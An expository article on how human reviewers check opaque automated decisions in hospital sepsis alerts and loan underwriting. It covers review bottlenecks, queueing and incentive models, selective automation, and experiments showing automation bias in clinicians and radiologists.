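# Human verification as a bottleneck in opaque automated decisions in medicine and lending

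## What it means to check an automated decision

Hospitals and lenders use software to make or suggest decisions about individual people. Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or recommendations about a patient, and newer tools draft consultation notes. Lending software turns an applicant's financial records into a credit score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. In both settings, a human reviewer often has to accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a nurse, a physician, an underwriter or an insurer's claims doctor.

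Human review protects patients and applicants only if the reviewer can determine whether a particular output is right. Verification means determining this before relying on the output, which takes time, expertise and information. Software produces outputs much faster than people can verify them, so the human check can limit the speed of the whole process or become a formality.

### A sepsis alert

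Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began showing nurses alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model (a large neural network fitted to past patient records). *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alerts are produced and handled. COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk from the electronic record in real time, or returns "indeterminate" if the data look unlike the cases it learned from. If the risk is high, an alert appears in the patient's chart, and the nurse picks a response from a list: will notify the physician immediately, treatment already in progress, no infection suspected. The physician then decides about antibiotics.

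The hospital sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Nurses passed on roughly 55% of alerts. Other hospitals arrange this differently. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that at the University of Michigan's children's hospital, bedside staff verify the vital signs that feed the alert, and a secondary screen and a bedside huddle follow. A review, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, found that the literature is inconsistent on who should receive an alert and what threshold should trigger escalation.

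### A loan application

Lenders differ in detail, but commonly the applicant fills in a form and the lender's software fetches a credit file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. The inputs can go well beyond past loans. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) lists court records, landlord testimony, employer information, insurance histories and, in some cases, social media profiles. A model computes a score from these inputs. The lender's rules then approve applications that score above one cut-off, decline those below another, and send the rest to an underwriter, who reads the documents and decides.

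People could check at several points in both cases.

| Point in the process | Sepsis alert | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Data going in | Bedside staff confirm the vital signs | The applicant corrects the credit file; a clerk compares stated income with payslips |
| Cut-off | The hospital tests the score that raises an alert | Credit-risk staff test the scores for automatic approval and refusal |
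| Single output | The nurse, then the physician, compares the alert with the patient | The underwriter reads a referred file |
| Override (a reviewer's departure from the output) | A colleague gives a second opinion | A manager countersigns |
| After the decision | Staff compare alerts with final diagnoses | The lender compares scores with repayments; a refused applicant disputes the decision |

Patients whose scores stay low trigger no alert, so nothing prompts staff to look at those scores. Applications at either end of the lender's scale are also decided without an underwriter. A hospital that moves its alert threshold, or a lender that widens its middle band, also decides how much work to send to people.

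### One output, the whole model, a contested decision

A nurse looking at an alert wants to know whether this patient has sepsis, while a validator tests the model as a whole by measuring how often its scores are right across thousands of patients. The validator needs ground truth to do this, which is the fact that shows whether an output was right, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a loan's repayment.

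*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) reports such a test of a model from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers compared its scores with later diagnoses in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The model did best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where a patient who developed sepsis scored higher than one who did not about 92% of the time. But when the researchers set the threshold there to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only one in five flagged encounters involved sepsis. At the University of Michigan, about one in eight did. So even when the model ranks patients well overall, the nurse still has to do nearly all the work of finding out whether a flagged patient has sepsis. The other 40% of sepsis cases stayed below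 the threshold, so no alert would have prompted anyone to check them.

Someone also has to carry out the validation and act on the results. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally. Several outside studies had found the first version of Epic's model poor at telling septic patients from others, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, by Epic's count.

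Ground truth, the outcome against which a decision is checked, can be unreliable or unavailable. The study counted a patient as septic when organ function worsened around a suspected infection, and it inferred suspicion from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones after the new model went live, which suggests the effect is small. However, the hospitals were already running alerts from the old version, which may have raised the earlier rates too. In lending, it takes months or years to learn whether a borrower repays (the feedback delay), and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

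An appeal is a check started by the person affected by the decision. A refused applicant may say that the file contains someone else's debt, or that the score missed a change in income. In some jurisdictions the law entitles the applicant to human review. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the model nor the underwriter had, but it covers only the decisions people contest, and people need some idea of what went wrong to contest one. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, reports that opacity makes it hard for people to understand a decision and so to challenge it meaningfully. It adds that human decisions can be opaque too.

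### Verifying and approving

A reviewer can approve an output by clicking, signing or letting it pass, whether or not she has verified it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the term "ritual review" for approval that no longer depends on understanding the output. They write about software engineers who approve code written by AI agents, and point out that the log records the same approval whether the engineer read the code or only saw that the automated tests had passed. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but its point about logs applies to any system that stores only the final approval.

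Verification can leave evidence, such as the documents a reviewer opened, a laboratory test she ordered, or a note of why she agreed. Hospitals and lenders keep these records unevenly. In San Diego, the record includes the reason a nurse chose when closing an alert, but nurses closed about 5.9% of alerts without giving one. The reason "Will notify" records an intention. Choosing it was associated with faster treatment, even after Boussina and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, so the choice was probably more than a reflex. But it does not show what the nurse looked at. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a stricter requirement at a children's service, where the physician reviews the patient's records and enters yes or no for whether sepsis has been ruled out. That entry is a judgement about the patient that someone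 can later compare with the diagnosis. An underwriter's written reasons serve the same purpose better than an approval code alone.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, depend on human review more than most tools. For *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) read 74 official documents relevant to their use. The guidance written for scribes treats the generated note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. Ontario's privacy commissioner also wants the software to flag unreviewed text. But the documents give much less guidance on how to check a note, how long the check should take or what evidence of it to keep. Corrections are good evidence that a clinician read the draft, but a lack of corrections could mean either that the draft needed none or that nobody read it.

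### Three sources of opacity

Verification takes more work when the reviewer cannot see how the system reached its output. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this opacity, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) summarises them as intentional secrecy, the technical illiteracy of most people, and the difficulty of interpreting the models.

Automated decisions are opaque partly for commercial reasons. Epic's sepsis model is proprietary, so a hospital that buys it depends on the vendor for information about how it works. Financial institutions often have no obligation to reveal their scoring formula or even its inputs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* reports that they usually keep these secret so that applicants can't game the formula and competitors can't copy it. If a lender bought the score from another company, its own underwriters may not know the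 formula or inputs either.

Most reviewers still couldn't check a decision if the formula were published, because few nurses or underwriters are trained to read a statistical model. Some models are hard even for experts to interpret. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes the current Epic model, which uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables and combines them through an ensemble of decision trees. A lender that scores applicants with the same technique has the same difficulty. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* takes from the philosopher Anders Søgaard a distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the data produced the model's internal settings, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Inference opacity is the problem for a reviewer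 assessing one patient, since she doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* argues that regulation and education can reduce secrecy and illiteracy, while the complexity is inherent to machine learning. Disclosure works best on simple models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate reoffending, which anyone with statistical training could assess if given access. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, is more doubtful that disclosing source code gives people a usable explanation. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), institutions defend opacity by citing gaming, trade secrets and technical inscrutability. The first two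 are reasons to withhold information, so institutions choose to hide much of what reviewers cannot see.

How much this matters depends on the kind of system. NEWS2, the early-warning score that English hospitals use, assigns points to each vital sign, and a nurse can add them up again in a minute. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 ignores age, frailty and laboratory results and raises many false alarms, so a transparent score can still be poor. But the nurse knows what the score leaves out and can allow for it. An underwriter can do the same with a paper scorecard for missed payments and years in a job.

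A clinician or loan officer cannot redo the calculation behind a machine-learned risk score. She has to gather her own evidence about the patient or applicant and see whether it supports the score, without knowing which of those facts the model has already used.

A language model that writes prose changes the task again, because a single note contains dozens of claims and any of them can be wrong. Guidance that Atiku collected warns of invented diagnoses, omitted treatments, "mediation" for "medication" and "does" for "does not". Checking this kind of output depends more on access to the source than on access to the model. A clinician who was in the room can check the note against her memory or a recording without understanding the model. A lender's employee who reads an automatic summary of an applicant's bank statements has to go back to the statements.

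### When checking becomes the bottleneck

A verification bottleneck exists when checking the outputs that need review takes more reviewer time than the organisation has. Suppose an underwriter receives 40 files in a day and can properly verify 20. She can verify 20 and leave the rest in a queue, verify 20 and sign the rest unread, or give each file half the time it needs.

The queue is easy to see because waiting files are dated. But she would produce 40 signatures by evening whether she shortened her checks, skipped some, or had time for every file. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as how long each file was open, whether she caught planted errors, or how the decisions turned out. For example, *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research finding that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and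 the patents they granted were less often valid. For skipped checks, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an invented case in which doubling the number of outputs, with the same staff, cuts the share checked from 60% to 40%.

None of this makes a bottleneck inevitable. Naito's argument concerns institutions that anyone can flood with submissions. It explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the volume follows a caseload that the hospital controls. That seems right for the number of patients but less so for the number of alerts, which also depends on the model and the threshold. San Diego's departments averaged 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, which does not by itself suggest a shortage of nursing time. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found a high alert burden with Epic's model and recommended silencing repeat alerts.

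### Why watching a machine is hard

A reviewer who has enough time can still check a decision poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a nurse may read "high risk" and stop looking for another explanation of a patient's fever, or an underwriter may take a good score as proof of income.

The underlying difficulty is older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of chemical plants and similar processes automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurred. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when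 the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they rarely use them.

Bainbridge's objection about competence applies to clinicians and underwriters more directly than the vigilance limit does, because they do not monitor dials continuously, and an alert or a referred file at least directs them to a particular case. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no obvious standard for judging those decisions and can only ask whether they look acceptable. To check them in more detail, she would need a computer whose methods and speed she can follow, even if another design performed better. Bainbridge also cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance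 worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) uses "verification burden" for the work of continually checking AI output against clinical judgement, and "automation complacency" for a reduced tendency to check. The review covered 21 studies of clinicians using AI, none of which measured verification burden, complacency or automation bias with a validated instrument.

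## Models of checking cost and review capacity

Naito writes the condition for avoiding a verification bottleneck as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the depth the institution wants, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

$$V \times L \le C$$

This is close to a definition, so the model is useful only when the terms change. V and C are easy to count, but L depends on what the reviewer has to do. Naito splits that work into triage (deciding what sort of statement an output contains), judging the statement by the standard for that sort, and acting on the judgement. A sentence in an AI-written clinical note may record what the patient reported, what the clinician found on examination or what the software inferred, and the clinician has to know which before she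 can check it. A more accurate AI system shortens the judging at best. It doesn't reduce the time needed to treat a patient after a confirmed alert or write to a refused applicant. Naito also expects triage to take longer when reviewers can't tell where a statement came from, though nobody has measured by how much.

### When load overtakes capacity

Suppose the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage g each year. Growth in volume and growth in time per case multiply, so 20% more cases and 8% more minutes per case make about 30% more work. Suppose also that capacity starts at s times the load and stays fixed. After t years the load has grown by a factor of (1 + g) to the power t, and it reaches capacity when that factor equals s:

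$$t^* = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If an institution has 50% more reviewer time than it needs and its review load grows 30% a year, it runs out of spare capacity after about a year and a half. Doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortfall by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years, because the load doubles in that time. A permanent 95% cut in the load would also only delay it, by 11.4 years.

Steady hiring helps a little. If the same institution adds a tenth of its original team every year, its review capacity keeps up with the load for about 2.3 years instead of 1.5. But compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth, so capacity can keep up indefinitely only if the workforce grows by at least the same percentage as the load. Slowing the load's growth helps more than steady hiring. With capacity fixed, halving that growth from 30% to 15% a year nearly doubles the original 1.5 years.

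The algebra is sound, but Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% figure is illustrative. Naito's exclusion of diagnosis by a fixed medical staff still applies. Lending seems to fall between that case and an institution open to any submitter. Anyone can apply, but the lender chooses which band of scores goes to underwriters and can narrow it when underwriters fall behind. Their load then need not compound, but automatic rules decide more applications each time the band narrows.

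### A lender short of 28 hours

A hypothetical lender refers 300 applications a week to two underwriters. A full check takes 20 minutes, so the week's applications need 100 hours, but the underwriters have only 72 between them. They can cut every check to 14.4 minutes, or check 216 applications fully and let the other 84 through unread. If they instead queued the extra 84 each week, the queue would hold 840 applications after ten weeks, and a new applicant would wait nearly four weeks at the rate of 216 checks a week.

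Now suppose that 5% of the outputs are wrong and that a full check catches 80% of errors. The 300 files then contain 15 wrong outputs, and underwriters with enough time to check every file would catch 12 and miss 3. If they let 84 files through at random, the 216 checked files contain 10.8 errors on average, of which they miss 2.2, and the unread files contain another 4.2. Expected missed errors more than double, from 3 to 6.4, even though 72% of files still get a full check. The errors they catch fall from 12 to 8.6. Institutions respond to the errors they observe, as Naito points out, so a manager who sees fewer corrections could easily conclude that the model has improved.

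The result of shortening every check is harder to predict because it depends on how many errors the underwriters would have found in the lost 5.6 minutes. If detection falls in proportion to time, they again miss 6.4 errors. If they find most errors in the early minutes, they miss fewer. For example, they would miss 4.5 if they still caught 70% in the shorter check.

Romanchuk and Bondar expect a much worse outcome, in which the reviewer stops verifying altogether instead of verifying a little less. They argue that this happens once the rate at which decisions arrive, G, exceeds the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, H, by some factor τ. The reviewer then has too little time per decision to work out how it could be wrong. For the invented lender, G/H is 300/216, or about 1.4. We can't tell whether that is past the threshold, because they do not estimate τ. They hold that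 their argument requires only that τ exists.

The manager's best choice depends on the shape of this curve. If underwriters find most errors early in each check, they should spread their time over all 300 files, at 14.4 minutes each. If fetching the payslips takes 15 minutes and they can learn nothing before then, such short checks would find nothing, and they should check 216 files in full. Each pattern probably holds for some tasks. An underwriter can compare a stated income with a payslip already on screen in the first minute, but may not learn why an opaque score is low until the end of the check.

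Romanchuk and Bondar also warn against adding automated checks as a remedy. In software, every passed test gives the reviewer another reason to approve code without reading it, and over time reviewers stop reading. A lender that put green ticks beside "income" and "identity" would run the same risk. The warning seems too pessimistic where software can do a check reliably, such as matching payslips, because the underwriter then has less left to check and L falls. Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system, since a signature on each decision no longer means much.

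### Whether checking saves time at all

Automation can also fail to save any reviewer time. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models tasks arriving at random to a human team, includes a break-even condition: checking plus expected repair must take less time than doing the task by hand. If the task takes m minutes, the check takes c, and the reviewer has to redo a share r of the outputs, the condition is

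$$c + r\,m < m$$

If a task takes 10 minutes unassisted, checking the system's output takes 3 minutes, and 10% of outputs need a 10-minute redo, the assisted route takes 4 minutes on average and saves 6. Even quite a poor system would save time, as long as the reviewer had to redo fewer than 70% of its outputs.

The time saving disappears if the reviewer can't see how the system reached its output and can only check it by doing the task herself, which makes c 10 minutes. Because she also has to read the output and resolve disagreements, using the system then takes longer than working alone. Partial opacity can have the same effect. A reviewer who always tries the 3-minute check first, but has to do the whole task in 70% of cases, also averages 10 minutes. An explanation therefore saves time only if it lets the reviewer settle enough cases faster than she could by doing the task.

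A hospital may accept this, because a second reading can be worth having even if it saves no time. The condition also leaves out most of the harm from errors that get through. *Queue & AI* counts these errors as the time the team spends on rework. But a wrongly refused applicant may go elsewhere without creating any rework, and the harm to a patient from a missed case of sepsis far outweighs the extra staff time.

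Even when the average falls, people may wait longer. Most assisted tasks are quick, but a few need long repairs, and *Queue & AI* finds conditions under which the average work per task falls while the average wait rises. The standard formula for one reviewer with random arrivals shows why:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here λ is the arrival rate, S the human time a task takes, and ρ the share of the day the reviewer is busy. Because S is squared, long tasks have a disproportionate effect on the average wait. Suppose a task arrives every 12.5 minutes on average. If each takes exactly 10 minutes by hand, the average wait is 20 minutes. Now suppose that with assistance, each check takes 3 minutes, but one draft in twenty needs another 100 minutes of repair. The average work per task falls to 8 minutes, but the average wait rises to 60 minutes because every task behind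 a long repair has to wait for it. A department could avoid much of this delay by passing long repairs to someone outside the queue.

Congestion also increases the total delay caused by each extra minute of checking. With ten patients waiting, one more minute on an alert adds ten minutes of waiting in total. So when attention is scarce, checking less carefully may be better for the queue as a whole, though it may be worse for the patient whose alert gets the shorter look.

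### Delay as a cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a price on checking. Their equation is part of a much larger theory of economic growth, but it can be read on its own:

$$c_H = w(S) \times \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

In this model, c_H is the cost of verifying an output, w is the value of the reviewer's time, S is her accumulated experience (not the task time, as in the queueing formula), and t is the feedback delay, the time until the ground truth arrives. An organisation verifies a task only if c_H is below a budget B, the most it would pay for the assurance. The budget is the easiest part of the model to apply. A lender that expects to earn £60 on a small loan can afford 20 minutes of an underwriter's time at £45 an hour (£15), but not two hours (£90).

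Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can anticipate how a case will turn out, but experts also earn more. If an underwriter with twice the experience earns 1.6 times the wage, verification becomes a fifth cheaper. If she earns 2.5 times the wage, it becomes a quarter more expensive. Catalini and colleagues worry about the second case. They also expect experts to become scarcer, since people gain experience by doing the routine work that firms now automate. Bainbridge had the same worry about individual plant operators. This loss of experience is plausible for underwriters who no longer see ordinary files, but the equation is theoretical, with no estimates for lending or medicine.

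The treatment of delay is much less convincing. If applicants for a one-year loan and a five-year loan submit the same payslips, reading them takes the same 20 minutes. Yet if ground truth arrives when the loan ends, the equation makes the second check five times as expensive. Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that verification includes the "duration of liability", the period in which an error remains undiscovered and the verifier has to answer for it.

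Liability is a real cost, but the reviewer's wage is the wrong measure of it. The cost of an error depends on the size of the loan and on how many more decisions the lender makes before finding it. If a fault in a score causes six bad approvals a month, a lender that notices after two months has 12 bad loans, and one that notices after 18 months has 108. The problem is clearer with refusals, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The delay is therefore infinite, and the equation implies that no refusal can be verified, even though an underwriter can often establish within minutes that a debt on the file belongs to someone else.

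Checking cost and reviewing time are clearer when counted separately, as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) does in an experiment on a review queue. Each review has a fixed cost of 10 units. Reviewing a failure takes five units of time, and reviewing a success takes one. With 40% failures, the average review takes 2.6 units of time, and failures take up about three-quarters of the reviewer's time. At the lower of the two submission rates, 0.6 per unit of time, one reviewer could audit at most 64% of submissions without falling behind.

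Separating the accounts also reverses the advice about delay. If errors will go undiscovered for years, a check on the day of the decision is worth more, because nothing else will catch them soon. In the equation, a longer delay instead makes verification less affordable.

### Choosing which cases people see

The invented lender let 84 files through at random, which is a poor way to choose. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, work out which cases a person should decide and which the system should decide alone. They consider yes-or-no questions on which the system gives a calibrated probability x, meaning that among cases it scores at 0.7, the answer is yes 70% of the time. If the system decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) now stand for the share of cases that people get right when they are told x.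 The designer should automate a case when

$$V(x) < \max\{x,\,1-x\}$$

and give it to a person otherwise. A perfectly rational reviewer would never meet this condition, since she could always copy the system and would depart from it only when she knew better. So the case for automating over her head rests on people using the system's answer badly.

To find out how people use AI assistance, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people online to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia, as true or false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, estimated the probability that each statement was true. It had no internet access, while participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another 20 dollars.

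Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the model alone 73.3%, but they were right on different statements. When the model gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds, but they still overruled the model too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the model. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

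The researchers used these results to design several policies and predicted how accurate each would be. They then tested the policies on new participants, who judged eight statements under each policy. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the model | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
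| People decide everything and see the model's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The largest error was for people working without the model, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also easy for them.

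Selective automation cut human time by more than half and raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people the probability for every case and letting them decide. In Naito's model, a permanent cut of that size offsets about three years of 30% growth. Showing people the probabilities for the cases left to them added almost nothing, which suggests that nearly all the gain came from dividing the work between people and the automated system.

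The rule needs changes before a hospital could use it, because it counts both kinds of error equally. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of Epic's updated sepsis model, about one in five flagged encounters at MetroHealth involved sepsis. Software that dismissed every flag would be right about four times in five but would miss every flagged patient who had sepsis. The method allows a designer to weight missed cases more heavily, but someone has to choose the weight. The designer also needs to know the right answers to estimate V(x), and a lender doesn't have them for applicants it refused.

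The rule as tested also does not account for the reviewer's time, since it sends her every case on which she does better than the system. A lender with too little reviewer time could rank the cases by how much a person adds. In this experiment she added 12 points at 50% and nothing at 33% or 69%, so the lender would first skip the files near the edges of the band.

### The price of vigilance

A reviewer with enough time and a well-chosen caseload may still decide that checking is not worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more likely as the system improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox.

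Suppose a check takes effort that the reviewer values at £2 and catches 80% of errors. Her employer can see whether the final output was right but not whether she checked, so it pays a bonus for each right output. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, checking changes the result in 4% of cases, so the bonus must be at least £50 to make checking worthwhile for her. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, the bonus must be at least £2,500. The employer would pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every output is right even without a check.

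Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that any scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs must cost at least a constant times 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a nearly perfect month, also have a minimum cost that rises as errors become rarer, but for a risk-neutral reviewer the proven minimum rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p grows fiftyfold, while its logarithm only slightly more than doubles. The evidence that costs rise as errors become rarer is therefore stronger than the evidence for how fast they rise.

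The proof also assumes that pay never falls below zero. In the example, an employer that could fine the reviewer £2,500 for each missed error would get the same effort, and her expected fines would be only 50 pence a case. Clinicians and underwriters face something like fines, such as discipline, dismissal or lawsuits, but only if someone finds the error and traces it to them. They also care about patients and applicants, which the model leaves out. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurements. People may also overlook rare errors for reasons unrelated to pay, which a bonus would not necessarily fix.

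Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer may rationally delay adopting the better system, rely on it without a reviewer, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The last option can let through more errors. In the example, a system that is wrong 5% of the time lets through errors in 1% of cases even with a diligent reviewer, while the better system lets through errors in 0.1% of cases with no reviewer. Losing the reviewer's vigilance is then a net loss only if the better system's remaining errors are much more harmful, or fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient or applicant.

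Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the system's output for a small share of cases where it already knows the right answer, and pay a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is £50, the reviewer expects £2 a case from checking, however rarely the system fails. For the invented lender, 15 planted files would take five of its 72 hours. Planted files work only if the underwriters can't recognise them, so old files with known mistakes are a natural source. Planting a false sepsis alert in a live chart could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, so a hospital would probably have to use past cases in a separate exercise, where staff would know they were being tested.

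Opacity also raises the bonus needed for right outputs, which triples if hidden reasoning raises the cost of a check from £2 to £6. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier, and Moehring recommends automating cases where the AI is confident and moving people to the harder ones. Moehring's advice helps with motivation as well as accuracy, because errors are more common among the remaining cases. If 30% of the remaining outputs are wrong, a £2 check needs a bonus of only about £8.

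## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

The 80% catch rate for the invented lender's underwriters, when they had time for a full check, was an assumption. Hospitals and lenders can rarely measure the real rate, because they learn the correct answer late or never. Experimenters avoid this problem by making some outputs wrong on purpose and counting how many the participants correct.

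### A system that gets worse without warning

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced physicians. Each recording came with a recommendation presented as an AI system's, which the researchers had edited by hand. They told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but the recommendations were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. Participants could replay each recording as often as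 they liked.

Their accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This method, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to make reviewers weigh the evidence before the recommendation can influence them. It showed no sign of helping. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. That gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. Judging twice also takes more of the reviewer's time. Schlicker and colleagues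 think judging first may still be worthwhile because it could keep diagnostic skills in use.

The judge-first group's initial answers also show how accurate people were without the system. Their unaided accuracy stayed level throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should beat the system alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. When the system was at its best, participants missed the first standard, making nearly two errors in ten while the system made one. In the later blocks, they met the first standard by beating the failing system but missed the second because they did worse than people working without it.

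Participants had little evidence to go on, which makes it less surprising that so few noticed. They never learned the right answers, so until the last block the only sign of trouble was that the system disagreed with them. Suppose a participant is right on 75% of recordings and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with a 90% reliable system on 3 recordings in ten and with a 60% reliable one on 4.5, a difference of one or two disagreements per block. If she believes the 96% figure, she thinks the system makes far fewer mistakes than she does. She should then expect it to be right in about eight of every nine disagreements, so it is quite reasonable for her to defer to it.

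The participants' ratings fit this account. The judge-first group lost confidence in their initial answers before their trust in the system fell, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. They recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor for malfunctions, since they can track results over many patients. A hospital that counted disagreements over a thousand recordings could easily spot a rise from 30% to 45%.

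One result casts doubt on whether feedback about outcomes would have helped individual participants. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which doctors treated a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as less sensitive. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, yet the doctors judged it more effective in the group labelled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

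Schlicker and colleagues list several limits of their study. Participants did one isolated task, with no patient to examine and no vital signs. Reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the mismatched traces from that of the 0% reliability. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent, and fatigue and time pressure would probably make them harder to catch. The sample was also junior, though experience made no difference to the results.

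### Wrong suggestions from a system that seems reliable

Experience did matter in an earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

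| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience mattered only when the suggestion was wrong, when it more than doubled the share of correct grades. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their overall accuracy alongside a good system could hardly tell a novice from an expert. Even the experts usually failed to correct a wrong suggestion. If the invented lender's underwriters did as badly, a full check of every file would catch three to seven of the week's 15 errors instead of 12.

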